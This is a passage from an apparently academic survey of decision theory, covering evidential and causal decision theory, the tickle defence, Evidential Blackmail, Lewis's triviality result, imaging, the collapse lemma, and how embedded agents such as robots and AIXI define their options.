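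But the gene leads people to smoke by making them want to, and the agent can notice whether she wants to. Suppose she feels the desire (the "tickle") and concludes that her probability of cancer is 0.8. She learns nothing more about the gene by acting on the desire, so the probability is 0.8 whether or not she smokes. In statistical terms, the desire screens off the act from the cancer. Smoking still has a value of −7, but not smoking now has a value of 0.8 × (−10) = −8, so EDT recommends smoking.

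The defence works whenever the common cause affects the act only through something the agent can detect in herself. She may not always notice a tickle, but Eells argued that she always has a "metatickle", her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) explains that he thought a common cause could affect her act only through her beliefs and desires, so knowing them should be enough to remove the correlation.

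*Functional Decision Theory* largely accepts the defence in the smoking case, and adds that the example is unfair to EDT in another way. If everyone in the population followed EDT and therefore didn't smoke, smoking and the gene would not be correlated. The agent's probabilities can be accurate only if she lives among people who decide differently from her, and she must also be unaware that they do.

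If the predictor in Newcomb's problem works from the agent's beliefs and desires, and the agent knows them too, then her choice gives her no further evidence about the opaque box. An evidentialist of Eells's kind therefore takes both boxes. This is a drawback of the defence for anyone who liked EDT because it one-boxes.

Soares and Fallenstein claim that the defence fails altogether in Evidential Blackmail, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Functional Decision Theory* that an evidentialist would pay even with perfect self-knowledge. For a system that has received the message and knows that the researcher is infallible, "I pay" and "there is no scandal" are either both true or both false. Learning about its own desires can't change this unless what the system learns rules out one of the two actions entirely.

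This argument works only if the researcher predicts the act itself. Suppose instead that the researcher reads only the system's settled desires, and that a rare glitch can make the system act against them. If the system knew it had a payer's desires, it would infer from the message that there was no scandal, and refusing through a glitch would not change that. If it knew it had a refuser's desires, it would infer that there was a scandal, and paying through a glitch would not help. It would do better to refuse in either case, so Eells's defence works against this researcher, but not against one who also foresees the glitches.

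The blackmail also needs an extremely good predictor, even without the tickle defence. Suppose the researcher predicts correctly 99% of the time, whichever way the system would act. Because scandals are so rare, most messages that reach a refuser come from her mistakes. The probability of a scandal given the message and a refusal is

(0.004 × 0.99) / (0.004 × 0.99 + 0.996 × 0.01) ≈ 0.28.

Refusing then indicates a loss of about $43 million and paying a loss of about $100 million, so EDT recommends refusing. A demand for $100 million succeeds only if the researcher is right about 99.8% of the time. A researcher who is right 99% of the time could still get up to about $42 million. Yudkowsky and Soares use a version in which termites would do $1,000,000 of damage and the demand is only $1,000. In that version, EDT recommends paying if refusing raises the probability of termites by just a tenth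 of a percentage point.

Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, argues that if the researcher predicts the system by simulating it, a system that sees the message can't tell whether it is real or simulated, since a simulation that could tell would be useless for prediction. The system should therefore reason more as if the message had not yet arrived.

Suppose, for example, that the researcher always shows the message to one simulated copy, and the system considers each sighting of the message equally likely to be its own. Given that it refuses, there are 0.996 expected sightings without a scandal, all in the simulation, and 0.008 with one, half of them real. The probability of a scandal is then about 0.8%, so refusing indicates a loss of about $1.2 million, while paying still indicates a loss of about $100 million. But this reply doesn't help if the researcher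 can work out the answer from the source code without running anything that resembles the system's experience.

### Ahmed's defence and the argument from riches

Ahmed (2014) defends EDT more directly in *Evidence, decision and causality*. He argues that an option matters for what it is a sign of, and that its causal role has no separate importance. He examines cases from economics, quantum mechanics and philosophical thought experiments in which causal knowledge seems to make a practical difference. In his review of the book, Weirich (2015) describes the dispute as being about whether rational choice aims at good effects or good news.

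Ahmed accepts one-boxing, and he and Huw Price have defended the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument for it. One-boxers get more than two-boxers on average, and everyone can see this in advance, so causal decision theory commits its followers to the option that foreseeably does worse. An evidentialist who accepts this argument does not need the tickle defence in Newcomb's problem, though she can still use it in the smoking case.

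Schwarz objects that comparing how people fare is relevant only if they all face the same choice. He imagines a host who offers known causal decision theorists a fine menu and known evidentialists only rotten meat or stale bread. The causal theorists eat better, but this is no evidence for their theory. Similarly, most one-boxers choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while most two-boxers choose between nothing and $1,000. Ahmed's side can answer that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what people will choose, whereas the host responds to which theory they hold.

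In Evidential Blackmail, the argument from riches supports either paying or refusing, depending on which systems one compares. Among systems that receive the message, those that pay lose $100 million and those that refuse lose $150 million. Among all systems the researcher targets, the refusers are richer by $99.6 million on average. An evidentialist who compares averages over everyone in Newcomb's problem must compare only the recipients here to defend paying. She has a principled reason to do so, because the system has seen the message, while the person in Newcomb's problem has not seen inside the opaque box. But her case for EDT then can't rest only on the claim that evidentialists get rich.

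Isaacs and Levinstein think Newcomb's problem was always a poor illustration of Lewis's charge, because some rival theories, such as functional decision theory, also recommend one-boxing, but without using the act as evidence. They offer a case without a predictor. John's captors have tossed a fair coin. They will release him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. First he goes through two rounds, and his captors erase his memory of each. In each round a light flashes red or green. The probability of red is 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the light so that any later flash is red too. He is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees red and doesn't know which round it is.

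If John doesn't pay, the red light gives him a probability of 0.9 that the coin landed tails. If he pays, the flash he sees is weaker evidence, because it may be one he rigged earlier. In a version where one flash is bright and the other dim, so that he never has the same experience twice, his probability of torture given that he pays is about 0.867. Under EDT, he should therefore pay if he minds torture enough, even though the coin has already landed and the dollar only makes red lights more common.

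The argument from riches doesn't help EDT here, because the captors torture payers exactly as often as non-payers. The tickle defence doesn't help either, because John's choice bears on what the red light means, and no feeling that precedes the choice can replace the choice itself. Ahmed would compare a theory to an ostrich only if it recommended tampering with one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fantastic. EDT doesn't recommend the pill, because taking it isn't evidence that anything is fantastic. Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill but still think John is mistaken to pay. They concede that EDT would probably give a different answer if it allowed only choices that still look best once the agent supposes she has made them, but they reject that restriction because in some problems it rules out every option.

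## Treating the action as a cause

Causal decision theory (CDT) keeps the expected utility rule but lets P_A reflect only what the action would bring about. Its supporters have formulated this idea in several ways. Allan Gibbard and William Harper used probabilities of counterfactuals, and David Lewis averaged over dependency hypotheses. Howard Sobel and James Joyce used imaging, which moves the probability of each possible world to similar worlds in which the agent performs the action. Others use the interventions of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, written do(A).

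Newcomb's problem shows what these versions have in common. Suppose the agent thinks she is as likely to one-box as to two-box, and that the predictor is right 99% of the time either way. Her probabilities are then:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Two-box | 0.005 | 0.495 |

Conditional on two-boxing, the probability that the box is full is 0.005/0.5 = 0.01. All four causal methods give a probability of 0.5 for both options. One-boxing is then worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000. The methods calculate this probability differently, and they give different answers in some other problems.

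### Counterfactuals and nearest worlds

Robert Stalnaker suggested the counterfactual version in a letter to Lewis in 1972, and Gibbard and Harper developed and published it in 1978. Write A □→ O for "if the agent did A, O would result", and V(O) for how much she values the outcome O. The expected utility of A is then

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × V(O), summing over all outcomes O.

So P_A(O) is the agent's probability that the counterfactual A □→ O is true. Stalnaker had explained in 1968 what makes a counterfactual true, using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, A □→ O is true at a world if O is true in the nearest world where A is true, meaning the one most similar to the starting world. Lewis allowed ties for nearest, and required O to be true in all the nearest worlds where A is true.

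Which worlds count as nearest depends on which similarities matter. According to *Subjunctive conditional probability* (Schwarz, 2018), the relevant worlds usually share our world's history until shortly before A, then diverge just enough for A to happen, and obey our laws of nature afterwards. If the agent is about to one-box and the opaque box is full, the nearest world in which she takes both boxes has the same past, so the box is full there too. "If I took both, the opaque box would be full" is therefore true exactly when the box is in fact full, which has probability 0.495 + 0.005 = 0.5.

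English allows another reading. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, imagines someone who took both boxes from a perfect predictor and left with $1,000. It sounds right to tell her that if she had one-boxed, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would be a millionaire. It also sounds right to say that the box she would have taken was already empty, so she would have got nothing. Causal decision theorists need the second reading, which holds the contents of the box fixed.

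The formula does not enforce this reading, and the theory is causal only because of what its supporters choose to hold fixed. Suppose we counted worlds as similar when they agree on whether the predictor was right, rather than on what is in the box. The nearest two-boxing world to "one-box, full" would then be "two-box, empty", and the nearest to "one-box, empty" would be "two-box, full". The counterfactual "if I took both, the box would be full" would have probability 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.01, the same figure that evidential decision theory uses.

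### Lewis's triviality result

This raises the question of whether some reading of "if" always makes the probability of a conditional equal to the conditional probability. Gibbard and Harper's formula would then agree with evidential decision theory (EDT) for every agent. Lewis (1976), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*, proved that no reading does this except in trivial cases. The proof is short, and the Newcomb table can illustrate it:

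1. Suppose "if two-box, then full" expresses a proposition whose probability equals P(full | two-box), both now and after the agent learns more.
2. If she learned that the box was full, her probability for "full" given two-boxing would be 1. So the conditional has probability 1 given that the box is full.
3. If she learned that the box was empty, her probability for "full" given two-boxing would be 0. So the conditional has probability 0 given that the box is empty.
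4. The probability of any proposition is the weighted average of its probabilities in these two cases. For the conditional, this is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.
5. But P(full | two-box) is 0.01, which contradicts the supposition.

The same steps work for any A and C, provided that A is compatible with both C and its negation. They show that the probability of "if A, then C" would have to equal P(C). The equation could therefore hold only if P(C | A) = P(C), which would mean that no such A is evidence for or against any such C. Lewis's *Probabilities of Conditionals II* (1986) extended the argument to close some loopholes.

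The reading that preserves the predictor's success gives the wrong answer once the agent sees that the box is full, even though it seemed to avoid this result when it gave 0.01. After she sees the full box, her conditional probability of "full" given two-boxing is 1. But on that reading the counterfactual is true only if she is going to two-box, and the probability that she will is 0.01.

Philosophers still disagree about what the theorem shows. Fitelson (2019), in *How to model the probabilities of conditionals*, objects that Lewis relies on an implausibly strong view of what makes a constraint on degrees of belief a rational requirement, a view Lewis later gave up in other contexts. Hajek, in *Triviality Pursuit*, argues against the equation with a further triviality result. Around 2010, Rachael Briggs, Robert Williams and Hannes Leitgeb each found similar results against the claim that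 the probability of a counterfactual equals the probability of its consequent when one supposes that its antecedent *were* true. Schwarz argues that none of these results refutes the claim.

EDT itself is safe from Lewis's theorem, because it uses P(O | A) directly and doesn't need a proposition that has this probability.

### Imaging

Lewis also described a way of revising probabilities that does match a conditional. Conditioning on A discards the worlds where A is false and scales up the rest in proportion. Imaging on A keeps all the probability and moves each world's share to the nearest A-world. If w_A is the nearest A-world to w, the new probability of C is

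P_A(C) = Σ P(w), summing over all worlds w such that C is true at w_A.

With the contents of the box held fixed, the two procedures change the Newcomb table as follows:

| World | Original probability | Conditioned on two-boxing | Imaged on two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box, full | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |
| One-box, empty | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-box, full | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Two-box, empty | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

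Imaging moves the 0.495 from "one-box, full" to "two-box, full", where it joins the 0.005 already there. Conditioning discards it.

Imaging on A gives C the probability of Stalnaker's conditional A □→ C. The conditional is true at w exactly when C is true at w_A, so both calculations add up the probabilities of the same worlds. Lewis also proved the converse, that if the revised probabilities always match the probabilities of a conditional, that conditional must be a Stalnaker conditional. An agent who is certain of every detail of the world gives every conditional a probability of 0 or 1. Because her revised probabilities match these, she is still certain of every detail after supposing A, so her revised beliefs pick out a single A-world. The conditional is therefore true in her world exactly when its consequent is true in that A-world, as Stalnaker's conditional requires.

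Peter Gärdenfors later generalised imaging so that a world's probability can be spread over several A-worlds. Sobel and Joyce use this general form. It requires a distribution over A-worlds for each world, but the mathematics does not specify where these distributions should come from.

Imaging also works for options the agent is certain she won't take. A warehouse robot that assigns probability 1 to taking the lift can still move the probability of each lift-world to ramp-worlds with the same floor, which again gives the ramp a 0.6 probability of success.

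### Dependency hypotheses

Lewis's own decision theory, published in 1981, puts the causal information into the states. A dependency hypothesis K is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on her options. The columns of the student's repaired exam table, such as "pass only if I study", are examples. The expected utility of A is

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K), summing over all dependency hypotheses K.

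V is value in Jeffrey's sense, so Lewis reasons evidentially within each hypothesis, but he doesn't let the act change the probabilities of the hypotheses. Newcomb's problem has two hypotheses, "the box is full whatever I do" and "the box is empty whatever I do", each with probability 0.5.

Brian Skyrms proposed almost the same formula but described the hypotheses differently. Each of his hypotheses fully specifies the factors outside the agent's influence. He wanted to avoid unanalysed counterfactuals because he thought ordinary ones were ambiguous.

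V(A and K) is undefined if the agent gives "A and K" probability zero. *Letters from Long Ago* (Rabinowicz 2009) explains that Lewis therefore had to assume that she gives "A and K" a positive probability for every option A and every dependency hypothesis K she considers possible. Lewis thought this reasonable because absolute certainty amounts to a resolve never to change one's mind. The assumption also prevents a dependency hypothesis from specifying which option the agent takes, since such a hypothesis would be incompatible with all her other options.

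### Interventions

Pearl's version uses causal models like those in Halpern and Piermont's theorem. P(O | do(A)) is the probability of O after an intervention replaces the action's equation and leaves all the others unchanged.

In a simple model of Newcomb's problem, the agent is disposed to one-box or two-box with equal probability, and she acts on her disposition. The predictor reads her disposition correctly 99% of the time and fills the box only if it predicts one-boxing. This model generates the table above. Under do(two-box), she takes both boxes whatever her disposition. The probabilities of each disposition and the way the prediction depends on it don't change, so the box is full with probability 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5.

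We can often calculate the effect of an intervention from ordinary conditional probabilities. If Z stands for all the direct causes of the action, then

P(O | do(A)) = Σ P(z) × P(O | A and z), summing over the possible values z of Z.

For the warehouse operator, the relevant cause is the state of the floor, and applying the formula changes the 0.84 in his log to 0.6 for do(ramp). The formula fails if some value of Z rules out the action. In the Newcomb model, for example, people with a one-boxing disposition never take both boxes, so P(full | two-box and one-boxing disposition) is undefined. The model's equations still give the answer, because they specify how the predictor responds to the disposition regardless of what the agent does.

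The causal model does the work here that the similarity of worlds does in imaging. Someone has to decide which variables to include and which of them influence which. The following table compares what the four versions require:

| Version | Required besides probabilities and utilities | Gives no usable answer when |
|---|---|---|
| Gibbard and Harper | Truth conditions for "if I did A, O would result" | No such counterfactual is true |
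| Imaging | For each world, one or more nearest A-worlds | There is no A-world to move to |
| Lewis | A list of dependency hypotheses | A has probability zero under one of them |
| Pearl | A causal model that includes the action | The model lacks an equation that the calculation needs |

### Coins that nobody tosses

Gibbard and Harper's weights add up to one only if each option has exactly one outcome that would result from it. Gallow tests this with a bet. Someone will toss a coin and offers to pay $1 if it lands heads, in exchange for $100. Anyone who accepts loses either $99 or $100, so nobody should accept.

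Suppose the agent doesn't bet and, as with the untossed coin earlier, there is no fact about how a bet would have turned out. Then "if I bet, I would lose $99" and "if I bet, I would lose $100" are both false. If they are false in every world, both have probability zero. The expected utility of betting is then 0 × (−99) + 0 × (−100) = 0, the same as for declining, so the theory permits her to accept a terrible bet.

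Lewis avoided this result by allowing a dependency hypothesis to include the chances of outcomes under each option. Here, the chance of heads would be 50% if the agent bet. Betting then has an expected utility of 0.5 × (−99) + 0.5 × (−100) = −99.5, so she declines.

Joyce doubts that there are always definite chances either. In his example, someone has one more child than she ever actually has, and the facts don't seem to settle the chance that this child would become a dentist. Joyce therefore requires only that P_A(C) lie between two bounds. The lower bound is found by giving C a chance of 0 in the unsettled cases, and the upper bound by giving it a chance of 1. Suppose the agent thinks it 50% likely that C would have a chance of 0.8, and 50% likely that it would have no definite chance. P_A(C) must then lie between 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. Imaging allows her to choose a number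 within that range, but the theory gives her no reason to choose one over another.

Lewis's and Sobel's theories can disagree even when the chances are definite. Rabinowicz considers an agent who has a hunch about the result of a chance process. Suppose a ticket costs $0.60 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. The agent is certain that the chance of heads is 0.5, but because of her hunch, her P(heads | she buys) is 0.7. Lewis's formula uses her conditional probabilities within each dependency hypothesis, so the ticket is worth $0.70 − $0.60 = $0.10. Sobel's formula uses the chances, so the ticket is worth $0.50 − $0.60 = −$0.10. Lewis thought such cases were harder for decision theory than Newcomb's problem.

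Rabinowicz prefers what he calls centred chances, which take account of what happens after the choice. In a world where the agent buys the ticket and the coin lands heads, the centred chance of heads given that she buys is 1. Her uncertainty about how the coin will land then becomes uncertainty about the centred chances, so she can no longer expect heads while being certain that its chance is 0.5. He says this change rarely affects what an agent should do.

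### A walk in the rain

Schwarz raises a different problem for Gibbard and Harper in the blog post *An argument against some causal decision theories*. In the example, it is raining heavily. The agent would enjoy a walk in dry weather (utility 5) but hate one in the rain (−5). Staying in has a utility of 0 or 1, depending on the weather. She has almost decided to stay in, so her probability of walking is 0.2.

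She could use "rain" and "no rain" as her states, but she describes them in a more complicated way. Let X be the claim that she walks if and only if she doesn't *actually* walk, where "actually" always refers to the real world. X is false whether or not she really walks. The state "no rain, or X" therefore seems to be another name for "no rain", and walking in that state seems to have utility 5.

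But if she is staying in, then in the nearest world where she walks, she walks but doesn't actually walk, so X is true there. So "if I walked, there would be no rain, or X would be true" is true whenever she stays in, and has a probability of at least 0.8. By the formula, walking is worth at least 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−5) = 3, and staying in is worth at most 1, so on this theory she should go out in the rain.

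Raising her probability of walking as she deliberates doesn't fully solve the problem. Walking becomes less attractive as she becomes more confident that she will walk, so she ends up indifferent when the probability is a little below one half, even though it should be obvious to her that she ought to stay in.

Schwarz concludes that the recommendations depend on how one describes the states, even when the descriptions are equivalent. A defender could reply that the state "no rain, or X" is too coarse to use. When the agent supposes that she walks, the state includes some worlds in which she gets soaked, so it shouldn't have a single utility of 5. Gallow's statement of the theory excludes such cases by requiring each outcome to settle everything the agent cares about in all its worlds. Imaging on individual worlds also avoids the problem, because it moves a rainy world to a rainy walk, which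 has utility −5. The reply seems to work, but it requires the agent to assign utilities to worlds or to sets of worlds, not just to descriptions that she knows to be equivalent in the real world.

### What would happen and what would have happened

We can use an intervention to predict what an action would lead to, given what we knew beforehand. After the event, we can also use what we have learned from it. Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, describe a student who skipped a revision class and failed, and ask how likely she would have been to pass if someone had forced her to attend. In Pearl's framework, we answer this in three steps: we update the model on what happened (abduction), set the action by intervention (action) and calculate the result (prediction).

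The exam student from earlier had a probability of 0.7 of passing only if she studied, 0.2 of passing either way and 0.1 of failing either way. Assume that her decision gives no evidence about which case she is in. Under do(study), her probability of passing is still 0.9. Suppose she didn't study and failed. This rules out "pass either way", so the probability that she would have passed if she had studied is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1) = 0.875. If she didn't study but passed, it is 1.

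She needs the 0.9 figure when she is deciding. The other two are useful for regret or blame, and she can't calculate them until she has chosen and seen her result. Park and colleagues distinguish both kinds of question from a third, in which we ask how she would have done if we had *observed* her attending. That observation would also be evidence about what kind of student she is.

Bradley (2021), in *Probabilities of Counterfactuals*, shows that later evidence is a problem for the view that counterfactuals report earlier chances. Jim is a canny investor considering ostrich futures, which most people think are a bubble. We can believe that if Jim does invest, he will make money, because he would invest only if he knew something others didn't. We can also believe that if he were to invest, he would lose money, because the market is bad. We treat his investing as evidence in the first belief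 and as an intervention in the second.

Suppose Jim doesn't invest and the futures then do well. We become certain that he would have made money, since his investment would not have affected the market. But the earlier chance of a profit may have been less than 1. Say we had given probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to that chance being 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively. The good result rules out a chance of 0 and leaves the other two equally likely, because 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 × 1. The expected earlier chance is therefore only 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. To avoid this mismatch, Bradley replaces the earlier chance with the judgement of an ideal reasoner who, at each time, has all the information it is possible to have by then.

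### Hedden's objections and Gallow's reply

These versions of CDT differ in how prominently they mention causation. The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that a decision theory based on counterfactuals is better than one based on causation and shouldn't be called causal. Gallow replies that the main causal decision theories have been counterfactual theories from the start.

One of Hedden's cases involves overdetermination. An agent wants a window broken, and somebody else has already thrown a rock that will break it. If she throws her own rock, which takes some effort, it will knock the other one aside and break the window. Her throw would cause the window to break, but the window would break even if she didn't throw. Hedden accepts that under existing versions of CDT, she should not throw, but he objects that this doesn't fit their guiding idea that one should choose actions likely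 to cause good results.

Gallow answers by distinguishing *token causation*, in which one event causes another, from *causal influence*, in which whether one thing happens makes a difference to whether another does. The throw would cause the breaking, but whether the agent throws has no influence on whether the window breaks. Gallow thinks token causation matters for responsibility, so the agent would owe someone a new window if she threw. He thinks CDT is about influence, though he admits that its founders sometimes wrote as if they meant token causation.

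In Hedden's case of constitution, an agent can go for a walk or sit at home before dinner. She enjoys walking for its own sake. She also prefers cake to jello, but the cook has already prepared one of them. Going for a walk doesn't *cause* her to go for a walk, so Hedden suggests that a causal theory would ignore the value of the walk.

Gallow works through Lewis's formula to show that it includes whatever the agent likes about the act itself, because it evaluates each dependency hypothesis together with the act. Suppose walking and cake are each worth 2, sitting at home and jello are each worth 0, and each dessert has probability one half. The two dependency hypotheses are "cake either way" and "jello either way". Walking is then worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, and sitting at home is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. Hedden has a third objection, which depends on deterministic laws of nature.

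Gallow also proves that the main versions give the same values under certain assumptions. Gibbard and Harper's formula matches Lewis's if each option has a definite outcome in every world and each outcome settles everything the agent cares about. Lewis's matches Joyce's if imaging follows the chances that would obtain under each option and the agent has no special evidence about how chance processes will turn out. One of these assumptions fails in each of the coin, dentist and premonition cases.

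The remaining disagreement with Hedden is over Lewis's view that it can be definite what the chances would be even when it isn't definite what would happen. Hedden doubts this, but so does Joyce, so the doubt doesn't separate counterfactual theories from causal ones. Gallow has the stronger argument on these cases, and the rest of Hedden's objection is mostly about the name.

### The collapse lemma

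A more serious challenge concerns when the agent should assess her counterfactuals. In Andy Egan's Murder Lesion case (2007), Mary is deciding whether to shoot a dictator. She wants to shoot only if she will hit him. A certain brain lesion makes people likely to shoot and ruins their aim, and Mary is fairly confident that she doesn't have it.

Suppose that 10% of people in Mary's position have the lesion, that 9 in 10 of those shoot, and that all who do miss. Of the remaining 90%, 1 in 90 shoots, and all who do hit. Let a hit be worth 10, a miss −10 and not shooting 0. Mary's probability for "if I shot, I would hit" is 0.9, so shooting has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8, and under standard CDT she should shoot. But nine out of ten people who shoot have the lesion. If she learned that she was going to shoot, her probability for the same counterfactual would fall to 0.1,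 and the expected utility of shooting would fall to −8.

Egan argues that Mary should not shoot, and she should use the causal beliefs she would have after choosing. The weight on each outcome is then P(A □→ O | A) instead of P(A □→ O). Egan also accepts the CDT answer to Newcomb's problem, which is to take both boxes, so this rule seems to fall between CDT and EDT.

Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, shows that there is no such middle position if counterfactuals work as Gibbard and Harper assumed. In a world where A is true, the nearest A-world is that world itself. So in every such world, A □→ O is true exactly when O is true. It follows that

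P(A □→ O | A) = P((A □→ O) and A) / P(A) = P(O and A) / P(A) = P(O | A),

which is the weight that EDT uses. In the Newcomb table, "if I took both, the box would be full" has a probability of 0.5, but given that she takes both, it has a probability of 0.005/0.5 = 0.01. An agent who followed Egan's suggestion would therefore one-box.

Ordinary CDT uses P(A □→ O) without conditioning on the act, so the lemma doesn't make it equivalent to EDT. But the lemma becomes a problem for CDT if we add the plausible claim that the agent should rely on her better-informed future beliefs. She expects to know what she has done, and if she updates on this in the usual way, her future probabilities for the counterfactuals will be the evidential ones.

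The proof assumes *strong centring*, the principle that no other world is as similar to a world as that world is to itself. Some philosophers reject this principle. The proof also assumes that the agent learns about her own act by conditioning on it, as she would with any other evidence. It doesn't require every counterfactual about outcomes to be true or false. Fusco shows that it also works for Lewis's counterfactuals about chances, so replacing "the coin would land heads" with "the coin would have a 50% chance of landing heads" doesn't avoid the result.

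A causal decision theorist can accept the lemma and conclude that Egan's argument only restates the evidential argument, which she has already rejected. Fusco prefers to question how people learn counterfactuals about chances. She compares them to claims about what "might" happen. If someone gives rain a probability of zero and then accepts that it might rain, she should raise the probability above zero. Conditioning can't do this, because it leaves a probability of zero at zero. If accepting a counterfactual about chances likewise changes an agent's beliefs directly, and not by ruling out worlds, the proof doesn't apply to it. But then P(A □→ [the chances would be such-and-such]) is no longer the total probability of the worlds where that counterfactual is true, and Lewis's formula would need another account of its weights.

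## Locating the action in a physical world

A decision table assumes that the agent can carry out whichever act it picks, and that the facts in the column headings would be the same if it picked another. But agents sometimes fail to do what they have chosen, and their choices have physical causes. Anyone who draws up a table for such an agent has to decide what its options are and, for each option the agent rejects, what else in the world would have been different had the agent taken it.

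### Actions that can fail

The obvious candidates for options are ordinary actions, such as going to the cinema. Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, argues that the expected utility rule gives wrong answers for these because it covers only the outcomes in which the agent succeeds. In his example, an agent is choosing between a film and a book at home. The agent can only get to the cinema by bus, and there is a 50% chance of a bus strike. Suppose the film is worth 10, the book 7 and a wasted trip to the bus stop 2. Under the rule, going to the cinema is worth 10. But setting out for the cinema is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, which is less than the book, so the agent should stay at home.

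A natural repair is to treat *trying* to do something as the option. Pollock describes someone who will get $10 for wiggling her left index finger in ten minutes, or $100 for wiggling her right one, which is paralysed and may not recover by then. Wiggling the right finger is worth $100 however unlikely she is to manage it, but trying to wiggle it is worth $100 times the probability of success. Trying is therefore better than wiggling the left finger only if that probability is above 10%.

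But people can't always try. Suppose someone shows you a wooden block, burns it in front of you and asks you to paint it red. Nothing you could do would count as trying. If the burning was a trick and you fell for it, you still couldn't try, even though the block is there to paint. So what an agent can try to do depends on what it will believe at the time, which it can't be certain of in advance.

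Treating decisions as the options has a different drawback. Deciding to run for Congress might make Pollock's wife angry, but running might not, because she might get excited about the campaign. The effects of deciding would then be a poor guide to whether he should run.

Pollock keeps ordinary actions as the options and changes the formula. The value of an action A becomes

P(can try A) × [EV(try A) − EV(do nothing | can try A)],

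where EV is expected value. The subtraction matters when the agent will get something whatever it does. Suppose it gets $10 in any case. Action A would add another $10, but there is only a 50% chance that the agent will be able to try it. Action B would certainly add $1. Multiplying A's total of $20 by 0.5 gives $10, which is less than B's total of $11. Pollock's formula compares the gains instead, which are 0.5 × (20 − 10) = $5 for A and 11 − 10 = $1 for B, so the agent should choose A. He shows that ranking actions in this way is equivalent to ranking policies of the form "try to do A if you can" by their ordinary expected value.

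### Options as labels

Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, argues that no ordinary description of an action, attempt or decision makes a fully satisfactory option, because an option shouldn't include anything the agent is unsure of. A walker who finds a bush may not know whether its berries are blueberries or poisonous tutsan berries. If "eat a blueberry" is one of her options, its expected utility leaves out the risk of poisoning. Even "raise your arms" implies that you have arms and are not a brain in a vat. If it were an option, you would have a reason to raise your arms simply because you would hate to be a brain in a vat.

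Options also have to be specific enough to distinguish everything the agent can choose. Schwarz borrows Richard Jeffrey's example of a marksman who adjusts his aim to the wind, in effect choosing among thousands of slightly different settings of his joints. "Decide to shoot at the target" doesn't distinguish between these settings. A description of the exact forces in his joints would single one out, but he couldn't be sure that it was the one he had chosen.

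Jeffrey's own solution was to represent an option by a set of probabilities, such as moving left with probability 0.8 and staying put with probability 0.2. Schwarz asks how a robot would work out these numbers. Suppose it assigns a 10% probability to a wall being in the way and, independently, 20% to the floor being slippery, which would halve its chance of moving. Its command to move left then succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.81. If the probability of a slippery floor rises to 60%, the probability of success falls to 0.63. A programmer could write the formula into the robot, but the robot also needs to be able to learn that other conditions matter.

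Schwarz therefore gives each motor command a label in the robot's probability function. L\* stands for the command L, but it doesn't describe a movement or an electrical signal. It is logically compatible with every ordinary claim about the world. The robot can still assign a probability to moving left given L\* and revise it as it sees what happens. When the robot chooses L\*, it becomes certain of L\*, and a reliable mechanism sends the command. Schwarz suggests that people work in a similar way, with internal control states in place of motor commands.

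This solves the problems of failure and fine detail, but it relies on the mechanism that turns the agent's deliberation into a decision. Schwarz imagines a demon who notices when someone is about to decide to turn right and makes her decide to turn left, and vice versa. If she has good reason to turn left, she will decide to turn right. He sets such cases aside by restricting decision theory to agents with full control over their decisions. A robot's designers can usually make sure that it sends the command it selects, but the mechanism that ensures this is also part of the world, and an embedded agent may have to include it in its model.

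### A model without an action variable

Pearl's version of causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an action by setting the variable that represents it. People include such a variable when they draw a causal model by hand, but Soares and Fallenstein point out that a sufficiently accurate physical model wouldn't have one. It would contain transistors or neurons, and the agent's action would arise from the behaviour of many of them together. Someone has to choose which part of the model counts as the action, and the results can depend on that choice.

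Soares and Fallenstein mention an agent that might overheat and whose actions require different amounts of computation. Suppose one plan is worth 10 but needs a long computation, which overheats the machine and shuts it down half the time, leaving it with nothing. Another plan is worth 7 and needs hardly any computation. If we intervene on the output, after the computation has finished, the first plan appears to be worth 10, because the intervention doesn't change how hot the processor got. An agent that actually computed this plan would average 5. We could include the heat by intervening earlier, when the machine starts one computation instead of the other, but the "action" would then be an extended process with side effects. Soares and Fallenstein think it plausible that causal models could represent such cases, but not obvious how.

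An agent may also be spread over several machines. Suppose three servers run the same program, a majority vote controls the warehouse robot, and all three are about to output "lift". If we set one server's output to "ramp", the other two outvote it and the robot still takes the lift. We have to change at least two, but the causal model doesn't determine whether we should also change the third, or a fourth copy that a competitor runs to predict the robot. If we change the competitor's copy, the prediction changes with the action and the robot would one-box in Newcomb's problem; otherwise it would two-box.

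AIXI, Hutter's model of a dualistic agent, avoids the question by using fixed channels. It has a finite list of action symbols, which are a little like Schwarz's labels. Each environment it considers is a program that takes the actions so far as input and returns the next observation and reward. To predict an action's outcome, AIXI feeds its symbol into every program that fits the history so far and averages the results, giving more weight to shorter programs. It can do this for every action because nothing inside these programs determines which symbol AIXI will send. But the programs receive only the symbols, so none of them can model how hot AIXI's processor gets while it is choosing.

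### When part of a model can count as a choice

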